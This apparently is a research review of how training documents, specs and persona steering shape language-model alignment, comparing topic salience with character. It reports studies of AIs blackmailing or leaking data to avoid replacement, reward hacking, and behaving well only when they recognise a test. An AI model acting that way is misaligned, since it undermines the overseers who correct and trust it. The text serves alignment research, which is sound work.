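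The researchers' second suggested mechanism is that a model might learn good behaviour from fewer examples during reinforcement learning if alignment failures are more salient to it. This is harder to accept for their own experiment, because its reinforcement learning included no safety training. But scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during this stage, so the model was learning something relevant. Under the first mechanism, the models trained on documents would be ahead before reinforcement learning begins, while under the second they would pull ahead during it.

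But the similar results on five of the seven tests are weaker evidence for salience than they seem. The documents may have had similar effects on those tests mainly because they had little effect at all. The gains over the baseline were substantial only on the Alignment Generalization Benchmark and the blackmail test, the same two on which the messages had different effects.

The two exceptions still support the salience explanation to some extent, because even the less helpful set of documents beat the baseline. On the blackmail test, for instance, the model behaved better with documents about misbehaving AIs than with no documents. If it had simply learned from the documents that AIs misbehave, it should have done worse.

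### Other explanations for the chat results

OpenAI raises test awareness as one alternative explanation. Many of the synthetic documents describe AIs under observation or in an experiment, so either set could teach a model to recognise tests and behave well during them. This is also a salience effect in a way, but the salient subject would be testing, and the improvement might disappear with real users.

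The results don't clearly favour this explanation. Both large gains came on artificial tests, as one would expect if it were true, and the real ChatGPT conversations showed no comparable gain. But the other artificial chat tests showed no large gain, and neither did the agent tests on average, though a model could presumably recognise some of these as tests too. The models reasoned in writing before they answered, so researchers could count how often each one mentioned alignment or the possibility of a test. If mentions of a test explained the gain, the gain should disappear in answers without them.

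Another difficulty is that the baseline model had no extra training. The other two trained on 340 million more tokens of synthetic text, much of it in the orderly, considerate style of AI assistants. Training on such text might improve a model's chat scores whatever its subject. A run on the same number of synthetic documents about another subject would test this, but the researchers didn't include one.

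Nearly every document in both sets also describes an AI that weighs two options and explains why it rejected one. A model could learn from either set that AIs think carefully before they act, and careful thought might well improve answers about difficult tradeoffs. That would be an effect on the AI's character, even though it doesn't depend on whether the AIs in the documents behaved well. Testing the model on the same decisions with a human manager in the AI's place would help separate this effect from salience, which should improve the manager's choices too.

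Finally, the message may have had little effect because there was too little training or it came too late. The researchers acknowledge that 340 million tokens may not be enough and that documents introduced earlier in training might have more lasting effects.

### Bad examples that leave a model better behaved

The models by Tice and colleagues showed a similarly odd result after post-training. Models that saw misaligned documents throughout pretraining had a rate of misaligned choices 8 points lower than the baseline, while for those that saw aligned documents the rate was about 22 points lower. By the earlier reasoning, the subject could account for up to 8 of those 22 points.

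This baseline is fairer than OpenAI's because the amount of training was almost the same with or without the added documents. Tice and colleagues also had a more plausible source for the improvement, since their post-training included safety examples that the documents could reinforce, about 150,000 in the fine-tuning data and another 26,000 in the preference data. OpenAI's experiment had no safety examples.

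Before post-training, however, the message mattered. Base models given aligned documents throughout differed by about 42 points from those given misaligned documents throughout, and only the aligned documents lowered the rate below the baseline. Post-training reduced the gap to 14 points. The improvement from bad examples therefore appeared only after post-training, and it does not show that the base model had learned only the subject.

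The effect also depended on when the documents appeared. When Tice and colleagues added misaligned documents after midtraining, the finished model was still worse than the baseline. OpenAI also added its documents late but found no such harm on chat tests. The difference may be due to the tests, since OpenAI did find harm on questions that resembled the misaligned documents.

### Two reasons to like cream cheese

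In other experiments, the message had a large effect. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) starts by observing that examples of good behaviour seldom show the reason for it. Someone who always orders the house wine may be saving money or may like the taste, and we would need to know which to predict what they will order when every wine is free.

The researchers wrote two specifications (specs), documents that describe how a model should behave. Both gave the model the same tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One spec explained these tastes by a wish for things to be affordable, and the other by a fondness for American culture. The researchers trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B, each on synthetic documents about a different spec, and then fine-tuned both on identical conversations about cheese.

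The copies generalised differently. The one with the affordability spec preferred cheaper items when asked about art, transport and fashion, and the one with the American spec took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese conversations. The researchers repeated the training four times with different random seeds, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

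This shows that the documents can determine which lesson a model learns from the same examples. It is less clear whether the message, rather than the subject, was the cause. Both sets of documents were about cheese, but they differed in how much they discussed prices and America. A model trained on millions of words about affordability may consider price first when choosing a painting simply because price is salient. Salience explains the American result less easily, since a model could bring up America constantly and still criticise it. A cleaner test would add a spec in which the model dislikes American culture and prefers Brie because it is French.

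Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment on six models. They wanted to know whether the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese conversations, or just changed its preferences directly. They measured this with

I = T(documents, cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T is how strongly a model shows the value in question. Suppose T is 0.5 with neither kind of training, 0.6 with the cheese conversations only, 0.7 with the documents only and 0.8 with both. Then I is zero, because each kind of training adds the same amount with or without the other. A positive I means that the documents made the cheese conversations more effective.

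Testing six models on two values gave twelve results. Six were clearly positive, one was barely positive, and five were indistinguishable from zero. The largest effect for affordability was 0.20, in Mistral's Nemo, which showed almost no effect for America. Llama showed an effect of 0.16 for America and none for affordability. The direct effect of the documents was much more consistent. In three models, the American documents produced more pro-American answers without the cheese conversations than with them.

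This replication is disappointing for developers of assistants, because the method is appealing as a way to guide what later training teaches. The direct effect is at least as interesting for understanding what documents do to a model, because it doesn't depend on later examples of the behaviour. But Baines and colleagues trained each version only once and scored the answers somewhat differently from Li and colleagues, so the variation between models may be partly chance.

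### Specs and self-preservation

Li and colleagues also tested their method on a more serious problem. An AI agent handling a company's email learns from the messages that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The spec for this experiment explains why fear of termination can distort judgment, and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were ordinary short conversations that fitted the spec, without email or tools.

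Training on both documents and conversations reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, training on conversations that included written reasoning reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%. With enough of these conversations, however, Qwen3 did almost as well without the documents. Li and colleagues warn that the advantage of the documents might disappear after a large amount of reasoning training. OpenAI had already found that the effect of different documents faded in this way.

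The experiment compares documents about a spec with no documents, so it doesn't separate message from subject either. Another of the researchers' experiments comes closer to separating them. They wrote three versions of a spec with the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third was as long as the second but added more detailed rules. They trained each model on the same amount of text.

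Explanations and detailed rules both reduced harmful actions, but explanations were better at preventing models from twisting the rules to justify harm. With the plain rules, Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases and Qwen3 in 6%. Detailed rules reduced the rates to 12% and 2%, and explanations to 2% and 0%. All three sets of documents covered the same rules, so the difference is hard to attribute to how often the subject came up. But the fine-tuning conversations apparently also followed each version of the spec, so they may account for part of it.

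The main result has held up in part. Baines and colleagues re-tested the released models and got rates close to the published ones, 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3. But they disagree with the original work about how well the effect survives contrary examples. After they replaced 2% of the fine-tuning answers with ones that contradicted the spec, Qwen2.5 took harmful actions 31% of the time, compared with 65% without the documents. With 20% replaced, the documents no longer kept the rate below the original assistant's 67%. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only when 80% of the answers were contrary.

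Baines and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to an inconsistency in the original results. One graph shows harmful actions at about 50% for Qwen2.5 with no contrary examples, while another shows 5% under apparently the same conditions. The higher starting rate has little room to rise, so the method looks more robust than it is.

Methods like this may work partly because of the later conversations. In an informal research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes adapting the approach to Gemini 3 Flash. The team first trained the model on documents about traits that Gemini supposedly has, then on synthetic chats that demonstrate them. It reports that the chats effectively instilled the traits, even in situations unlike the training examples.

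### The same paperwork for two kinds of clerk

The invented world of trading ships has a more carefully matched pair of messages. The documents about clerks who follow a charter have a counterpart set in which the clerks always choose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues planned both sets together. The model that chose each document's title, audience and outline was given only a 52-word description of the clerks' work, and neither rule. The same writing model then produced two versions of each document, one for each kind of clerk. Both versions used the same formats, which ranged from incident reports to job descriptions. A control model was trained on ordinary text of the same total length.

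All the models were then fine-tuned as described earlier, on assignments where both rules favoured the same crew. When the rules later conflicted, the model trained on the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, about as often as the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter. If the documents had only made clerks and ships salient, the two models should have made similar choices.

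Even these sets don't match perfectly, because the profit rule is entirely about cost, which the charter never mentions. The profit documents may have worked partly by drawing the model's attention to prices. But the models' behaviour after contrary fine-tuning suggests that attention isn't enough. A few contrary examples had turned the model with the charter documents towards profit, though it still mentioned the charter about as often. Similarly, when 2% of the examples favoured the charter, the model with the profit documents chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time.

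The type of later training also mattered. In another experiment, the researchers added the effects of the charter documents to a finished assistant, Gemma 4 26B. After fine-tuning on the ambiguous assignments, it followed the charter 34 points more often than the control. When the researchers instead used reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew.

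A version that reasoned in writing showed how this can happen. It often used the charter's concepts to narrow down the options, and sometimes quoted phrases it had seen only in the documents, but still picked the cheapest crew. The charter clearly affected the model's reasoning but didn't determine its choice. OpenAI's agent tests may have failed to distinguish the messages for a similar reason. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever gets the task done, and may weaken a message's influence on a model's behavior without erasing the model's knowledge of it.

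### Comments in one character's voice

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026) keeps the subject of the text fixed in another way. Minder and colleagues kept the original documents and added only the short first-person comments described earlier, which give one character's opinion of each document it comments on. In their main experiment, they trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They added comments to every document that a classifier marked as harmful, and to a set of harmless documents with the same total length. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text.

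The researchers took care to change nothing else. The model couldn't use a comment to predict the rest of the document, so it learned the same things from the original text with or without the comments. One comparison model trained on the documents without comments. For another, the researchers excluded the harmful documents from what the model learned to predict. All the models then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations in which another model had written the answers in the commenting character's voice.

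Filtering out harmful material did not improve choices on the researchers' test of moral dilemmas, while adding comments to harmful documents from the start of pretraining cut the rate of risky choices by 18.2 points. If salience were the explanation, the filtered model should have done better, because filtering makes harmful subjects rarer, whereas comments leave all the harmful material in place and add moral discussion to it. On a second test, with four options per question, the model trained with comments picked the option that complied with the character's written values 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% without comments and 25% for guessing.

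The models' values seem to have changed, at least relative to one another. When the researchers ranked 16 values by how often the models' choices favoured them, truthfulness and justice came top for models with comments from the start, while learning and creativity came top for all the others. The one exception to the improvement was on dilemmas about accepting correction from humans, where the model with no comments behaved best.

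These differences were small in the base models, before post-training. Scores on the test of written values were 52.1% with comments and 49.3% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the gap on the dilemmas was 2.8 points. Minder and colleagues conclude that pretraining can instil values in a character, but that post-training must connect the assistant to that character before those values affect the assistant's behaviour.

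This pattern fits the persona explanation fairly well. The researchers gave the base models the questions as plain text, outside any chat format, so little in the prompt suggested that the commenting character was the one answering. If half a percent of moral commentary had made good conduct salient for every speaker, the base model should have chosen better answers without any cue about who was speaking. However, models this small are poor at multiple-choice questions before post-training, and they all scored near chance on the hardest questions, so the test could have missed a real difference. Putting the character's marker before the answer would be a simple way to test the persona explanation further.

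Another experiment tested whether the values came from pretraining. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited one article of the written values, then asked questions that called for it. The model with comments still cited the missing article about a fifth as often as usual, while the model without comments never did. This shows that the assistant had taken something from the comments. But citing an article is closer to mentioning a subject than to acting on it, and the ships' clerks show that a model can do one without the other.

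### Doubts about the comparison with filtering

The failure of filtering is less informative than it looks, because the filter was crude and a more accurate one might do better. Minder and colleagues had a stronger model recheck 975 documents that the classifier had placed in its most harmful category. The stronger model put 2.7% of them in that category and rated 61% harmless. Many were safety data sheets, source code and similar text. Removing them may have deprived the model of useful text without much reducing its exposure to harmful ideas. The check didn't measure how many harmful documents the classifier had missed.

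This filter also removed harmful text on any subject, whereas the one Tice and colleagues used removed text about AI and did reduce misaligned choices. If the problem is a model's expectations about AI characters, removing text about AI should help more.

The dilemmas had problems too, since a recheck found that only 42.8% of the labels marking choices as risky were clearly correct. The researchers used only dilemmas with correct labels, and including the doubtful ones did not change the order of the models. A more serious limitation is that they trained each model only once, so their error estimates cover the choice of test questions but not the variation between training runs.

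Model size also seems to matter. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, comments reduced risky choices by only 2.2 points. Minder and colleagues take the larger effect in the bigger model as a sign that the method improves with scale, which is encouraging, but the evidence comes from only two model sizes.

Nobody has yet trained a model whose comments express bad values about the same documents. The closest versions, one with third-person comments and one with summaries, did not express opposite values. Training with a character who has the opposite values would show more directly whether a model adopts whatever its future self appears to believe or benefits from any first-person moral commentary.

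### When a message contradicts what the model already knows

A message may also be easier to teach when the model has no prior opinion about it. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained models on documents that present reward hacking as acceptable, then gave the models reinforcement learning tasks on which they could cheat. Models that learn to cheat on such tasks can become misaligned more broadly, and the documents were meant to prevent this by breaking the link between cheating and bad character.

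The models came to describe reward hacking favourably and were more approving of their own cheating, but they still became broadly misaligned once they had learned to cheat. In the same setting, describing the cheating as acceptable in the instructions during reinforcement learning prevented the misalignment. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents that introduce a new association can predictably steer what a model learns later, but documents that contradict an existing association have unreliable effects.

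This may explain some of the disagreement between the other studies. The ships' charter was new to every model, and the models had learned little that linked cream cheese with affordability, so the documents didn't conflict with earlier training. OpenAI's documents were about AI and deception, and any large corpus already contains a great deal of text about that. Their message had a clear effect in situations that closely resembled the documents, but elsewhere the model may have relied on what it had learned before.

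The results on self-preservation fit this explanation less well. Stories about AIs that resist being shut down are also common, yet the documents by Li and colleagues greatly reduced harmful actions by an agent that faced replacement. The results may differ because Li and colleagues then trained their model on conversations that applied the same principles, while OpenAI then trained its models on mathematics and code.

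## Probing and steering topics and characters inside the model

A model's output shows only the combined effect of the topic and the character speaking. Researchers can look for each separately in the model's activations, and can change those activations while the model writes. If the model represents topics and characters separately, researchers should be able to make it bring up AI takeover more often without making the character treacherous, and to make the character treacherous without bringing up AI.

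### Finding a direction and adding it

Researchers usually start with two sets of texts, one with a trait and one without it. At any layer of the model, the activations for a token are a list of thousands of numbers, h. The researchers average these lists over each set and subtract one average from the other:

v = (mean of h with the trait) − (mean of h without it)

The result, v, is a direction in the space of possible activations. To read the trait in a new text, they calculate how far its activations lie along v, which is called the projection:

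reading = (h · v) / |v|

Here h · v means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results, and |v| is the length of v. To steer the model, they add a multiple of v to the activations at each token as the model writes:

h → h + c × v

A larger c gives a stronger push, though too strong a push makes the text incoherent.

Each step can confuse a character with a topic. Suppose activations had only two numbers, one for crime as a subject and one for the speaker's cruelty. If the cruel characters in the sample often talk about crime, their average might be (3, 4), while the average for the kind ones is (0, 0). Then v is (3, 4), with a length of 5. A police report with activations of (3, 0) gets a reading of 9/5, or 1.8, although nobody in it is speaking cruelly. Steering with v adds crime as well as cruelty, so a researcher who sees more cruel remarks can't tell which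 caused them.

Matching the texts helps separate character from topic. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) describes 200 pairs of sentences for each of five personality traits, with the sentences in each pair matched for topic, length and grammatical structure. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) instead compares different answers to the same prompts. But answers to the same question can still differ in subject. For example, an honest person asked about a lost wallet will talk about finding the owner, while a thief will talk about spending the cash.

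Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, mention earlier cases where steering had unwanted effects, such as a "happiness" direction that made a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. They built a direction from unsafe and safe answers, then used a small sparse autoencoder to split it into parts. Some parts were related to refusing requests, which is strange for a direction for unsafe answers. These parts were not just noise, because removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

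A direction that detects a trait well may be poor at producing it. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a study by Frising and Balcells in which directions for the five broad personality traits worked well as probes but less well for steering. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) cites a proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath that steering vectors are not uniquely identifiable, meaning roughly that more than one direction can account for the same behaviour. Successful steering therefore shows that a direction can affect behaviour, but not that the model normally uses that direction to represent a character.

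### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced the term *persona vectors* for directions that correspond to character traits, such as evil, sycophancy (agreeing with people whether or not they are right) and a tendency to make things up. Marks and colleagues write that adding these vectors produced the traits and that prompts, examples and training data could all shift a model along them. Asking a model to play a character and training it to be one therefore seem to affect some of the same internal directions.

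Chen and colleagues developed the method for post-trained models. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, applied it to base models, using 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B. A base model does not reliably follow an instruction to be evil, so they described a character called Alex, who intends to cause harm in one version and is harmless in another. The model then continued a text about what Alex would do in a situation such as finding his neighbour's wallet.

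Another language model scored the continuations, and the researchers kept only the coherent ones that clearly expressed the intended trait. They computed the evil vector by subtracting the average activations for the harmless Alex from those for the evil Alex, and used the same method for sycophancy, rudeness and humour. To test a vector, they added it to the model's activations while the model continued 20 neutral prompts and measured how much the trait score rose.

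Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Text from earlier checkpoints was too incoherent for the method to work, so the directions may have existed sooner. The vector for evil had nearly its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues explain the order of the traits partly by frequency. They argue that evil is shallow and very common online, whereas humour requires skills that the model is still learning. This is plausible and would resemble the early development of embeddings for common factual relations. But the main text has no corpus counts to support it, and humour may be harder to learn than evil regardless of frequency. Four traits are too few to separate the effects of frequency and difficulty.

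Vectors from very early checkpoints also steered both the final base model and the finished assistants, though later ones generally had more effect. The cosine similarity between the first usable vectors and the final ones was about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This is a considerable overlap, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always very close to a right angle.

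Post-training changed how strongly the vectors acted. Fine-tuning on example answers weakened only the vector for rudeness, presumably because the examples were polite. Preference training, the next step, weakened the vectors for evil and sycophancy. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that the Assistant is built from traits formed in pretraining, in line with the persona selection model. They found much the same in another model, Apertus-8B, except that its vectors for evil had almost no effect on the finished assistant unless they were taken after the first 13 trillion tokens of training.

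The researchers also checked whether the vector for evil depended on the kind of text. They extracted one version from descriptions of Alex, another from dialogues and a third from stories. The vector from descriptions raised the evil score by 11 points out of 100 in descriptions, 22 in dialogues and 7 in stories, and the other two vectors had some effect in every format. This suggests that the vectors capture more than the kind of document they came from.

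The test does not rule out a shared subject, because evil characters in all three formats probably mention theft and threats more often than harmless ones do. The vector's meaning also changed during training, as the continuations used to build it contained more and more sadism (harm done for pleasure), especially early on. Because Alex is a human with one exaggerated trait, the results provide little evidence of how a base model predicts an AI will behave.

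### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied whole characters. They had three post-trained models play 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and ghost, and asked every role the same 240 questions. They averaged the activations over each role's answers to get a vector for that role, then looked for the directions in which these vectors differed most.

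The most important direction was similar in all three models. It ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant was very near the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the *Assistant Axis* as the default Assistant's average activations minus the average for all the other roles.

Moving a model along this axis affected who it claimed to be. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen 3 32B said Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Without steering, prompts that assign the model a harmful role produced harmful answers between 65% and 89% of the time. Steering towards the Assistant reduced that rate.

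To see what the axis meant before post-training, the researchers took it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions. They gave the base models openings such as "My job is to" and collected 400 continuations of each opening at each steering strength. The more they steered towards the Assistant, the more often the speaker was someone like a therapist or a consultant, and the less often someone with a religious or spiritual purpose. After "I would describe myself as", words such as "friendly" and "helpful" became more common.

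Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters and that post-training adds the association with being an AI. This is some of the best evidence that base models represent kinds of speaker, because the openings imply a speaker without naming one. It also fits the story experiments, which suggest that roles such as "polite adviser" may matter more than whether the adviser is a human or a machine.

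But a change of topic could produce part of the same result. Priests write about God and therapists write about feelings, so steering that made religion a less likely subject would also make priests less likely speakers. One could test this by steering the base models on openings with no obvious speaker, such as "The oldest building in the town is". If steering made the completions mention churches less often, the axis would have to represent more than the type of speaker.

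The researchers also compared base and post-trained Gemma models. They gave the base model the role-play answers that the post-trained one had written and repeated the analysis on its activations. The main directions were nearly identical in the two models. This suggests that the base model already distinguished these characters, but both models processed the same answers, and a bard's answers differ from a consultant's in vocabulary and subject as well as in speaker.

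The subject of a conversation is also closely related to a model's position on the axis. In simulated conversations, the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the model's reply. Requests for code and practical instructions kept the model near the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and questions about what the model experiences moved it away. Perhaps these subjects call for a different character, or perhaps the axis partly measures the subject itself. The conversations can't distinguish these explanations because the subject and the manner of the reply changed together.

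Distance from the Assistant is also a poor measure of values. Across the roles, models further from the Assistant tended to give more harmful answers to a follow-up question, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, even though the demon's answers were more harmful. If a persona requires consistent values, the axis captures only part of the difference between personas.

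On ordinary chats, the directions that distinguish characters accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the replies.

### The "toxic persona" feature

All the directions described so far require someone to choose a trait or a list of roles in advance. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the full report of OpenAI's work on bad car advice, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for the relevant directions. They trained it on activations from some of GPT-4o's pretraining text, which gave about 2.1 million features.

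Wang and colleagues gave 44 prompts to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then steered the model with each feature to find those that affected its behaviour. The strongest one is most active on speech by morally questionable characters, and on prompts that tell a chatbot to take on a persona so that it will break its rules. They call it the "toxic persona" feature.

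Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The feature's activity also separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones. The activity rose even when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, before any misalignment showed up in the model's answers. Because the feature comes from pretraining text, these results support the view that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already has.

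The other features among the ten strongest look less like characters. Several represent sarcasm or satire, and others represent conflict in fan fiction, scathing reviews and first-person narrative. Wang and colleagues note that many of these features encode properties shared across long stretches of a document. A scathing review, for example, is a kind of text rather than a kind of character, and its author may be honest. Even the description of the toxic persona feature covers a topic, dysfunctional relationships, as well as toxic speech.

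The toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual mistakes, whereas a feature for satire did. So "misalignment" in these models may be a mixture of several ways of writing, only some of which involve a bad character.

Vetter and colleagues repeated the search in four smaller models with public weights. Steering Gemma 3 27B with a feature for a harmful chatbot persona produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Steering with randomly chosen features almost never caused misalignment, so the effect depends on the direction in which the activations are changed.

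They also ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated 23 of these features. The top documents for features about villains and domination were concentrated in a few topics. For features about sarcasm or getting around restrictions, the top documents varied widely in topic, and in some cases no topic made up more than 10% of them. The villain features could therefore be partly topic features, but topic is a poor explanation for the sarcasm features.

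How often a feature was active in the documents correlated only weakly with how much misalignment it could cause (0.17, not significant for 23 features). This doesn't rule out a role for frequency, because the researchers sampled equally from 24 topics. A feature for a rare topic would be active more often in their sample than in a natural corpus.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. The feature with the largest drop is active on web pages that explain things in a neutral, practical tone. In chats, it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Adding it to the misaligned models reduced their misalignment to below 1% without making their answers incoherent.

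The researchers also had the model answer the same questions in two roles, as the assistant and as a user. Of all the features that were more active in the assistant's answers, this one ranked ninth. The comparison changes the speaker but not the questions, so it is better evidence than the web pages that the feature is linked to the role. Still, those pages are mostly one kind of document, so the Assistant's manner may come as much from consumer advice columns as from any character.

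### Steering with a bridge

Anthropic gave the best-known demonstration of steering a model toward a topic in May 2024. Templeton and colleagues had found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic reported that when researchers amplified the feature, Claude brought up the bridge in answer to almost any question. The company released this version to the public for 24 hours as Golden Gate Claude.

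Golden Gate Claude recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10. When a user requested a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. This is close to salience in the strict sense, because the bridge appeared both in the Assistant's own advice and in a story about another character.

The feature also affected how the model described itself. Claude would normally say that it is an AI with no physical form. The steered version said "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described the bridge as its body. The feature was mostly active on text such as travel tips and descriptions of San Francisco, but a researcher who had seen only that answer might have concluded that it represented a talking bridge character.

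Anthropic described both the change of subject and the change of identity in its announcement of the demonstration, but did not report whether the subject changed at a lower steering strength. If so, one could steer just enough to make a topic salient without changing the speaker. The change of identity might also be just another case of the bridge turning up in an answer, since the question "What do you look like?" practically invites a description of whatever is most salient.

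Templeton and colleagues found that the Golden Gate Bridge feature was also weakly active on similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that in a typical text where the feature is active, the bridge is irrelevant even by Anthropic's own measure. The name fits the feature when it is very active, as it was in the demonstration. Steering that strongly may be weak evidence of what the feature does when the model is writing normally.

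Another of Anthropic's examples, closer to the problem of scheming, involves a feature that became active when Claude read scam emails. When researchers amplified it, Claude wrote a scam email on request, which it would normally refuse to do. On the simplest salience account, amplifying the feature should make Claude mention fraud more often, including in warnings. But the user had asked for a scam email, so the feature may have made that kind of document more likely without making the writer dishonest in any other way.

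Directions for characters also contain topics. Marks and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues broke down their vector for "evil" into sparse autoencoder features, which included psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. These features are active on pretraining text that illustrates the same concepts. Manipulation and insults could be part of a description of how an evil character behaves. Conspiracy theories are harder to place, since a historian may write about them at length and many cruel people have no interest in them.

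A model that shows a mixture like this may still represent evil characters, since people also recognise a type of person partly by what they talk about. But if adding the "evil" vector makes a model both nastier and more prone to conspiracy theories, one can't attribute the nastiness to a change of character alone. Directions for different traits can also overlap. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the vectors for evil and rudeness developed in parallel during pretraining, and suggest that the model's representations of the two may be intertwined.

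### Training on different amounts of toxic text

Unlike these studies, Li, Chen and colleagues' *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) changed how often a concept occurred in the training text. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a base model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models at each level, on between 20.1 and 25.7 billion tokens.

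The idea came from a much smaller experiment. A model often has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some concepts have to share directions. Li and colleagues define the *entanglement* of a concept i as its greatest overlap with any other concept:

E(i) = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Each v has length 1, so E is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it shares a direction with another concept. A toy model with four dimensions had to learn 12 patterns, so the average entanglement could not be lower than 0.43. In practice it was around 0.8. A pattern that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others. As the researchers made it more common, its entanglement fell towards the average.

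This suggests that if toxic text is rare, a model may represent toxicity along nearly the same direction as something unrelated. Steering away from toxicity would then also damage the unrelated concept. With more toxic text, the model might represent toxicity along its own direction.

To test this in Olmo-1B, Li and colleagues trained probes to tell toxic from harmless statements, using the activations of each attention head (a small unit within a layer that combines information from different tokens). Average probe accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the model trained on none, but the difference was statistically significant. The model trained on 4chan text also had more heads with unusually high probe accuracy. Li and colleagues did not measure entanglement in Olmo-1B. Higher probe accuracy means that toxic and harmless texts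 are easier to separate, but it doesn't show that toxicity has little overlap with other concepts.

They then scored the toxicity of the models' own writing from 0 to 100, with and without steering away from toxicity. The table shows the scores on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about groups of people. The loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so a rise in loss means the intervention made those predictions worse.

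| Intervention | Clean text: toxicity | Clean text: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without any intervention, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, but even weak steering made it much less toxic than the clean model. The pattern was the same on a second set of prompts, chosen because they tend to produce toxic continuations. With 10% toxic data, the score on these prompts rose from 31.2 to 46.1 without intervention but fell from 13.3 to 7.1 with strong steering.

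Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data. It rose beyond that share but stayed below the level for the clean model. Conventional post-training also worked better on models trained with some toxic text. After preference training, toxicity on ToxiGen fell from 38.9 with no 4chan text to 26.9 with 15%, and was 29.3 with 20%. Li and colleagues recommend finding the best share of toxic text by experiment, and it could well be different for a larger model.

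The losses fit the entanglement explanation less well. If toxicity had a more separate direction in the 4chan model, steering should have done less damage to its other abilities. But strong steering raised that model's loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. Perhaps the same nominal strength pushed its activations further. Comparing the models at a similar loss is fairer. At a loss of 2.65, the 4chan model had a toxicity score of 16.3, while the clean model scored 28.3 even at a higher loss of 2.72. The 4chan model was therefore easier to steer at a similar loss, though a less entangled direction may not be the reason.

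These results help to separate how well a model represents a concept from how it behaves. Adding toxic text made the model write toxic text more often, but it also made toxicity easier to detect and remove. If stories about scheming AIs work the same way, filtering them out would make a base model write about scheming less often, but might also make scheming harder for developers to detect with a probe.

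However, the experiment can't separate frequency from persona. The 4chan posts both made toxic language more frequent and introduced many thousands of rude people in a recognisable kind of forum. The untreated model may have become more toxic because toxicity was salient whoever was speaking, or because it was more likely to write as a forum user. A useful comparison would be a model trained on the same amount of toxic language, quoted by people who disapprove of it, such as moderators and researchers. If that model's own writing were no more toxic than the clean model's, persona would matter more than frequency.

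### A test that crosses topic and role

To separate the effects of concept frequency and persona properly, one could steer a model along a topic direction while keeping the role fixed, and along a role direction while keeping the topic fixed. Both experiments could then be repeated in models that differ only in how often the topic appeared in their training data.

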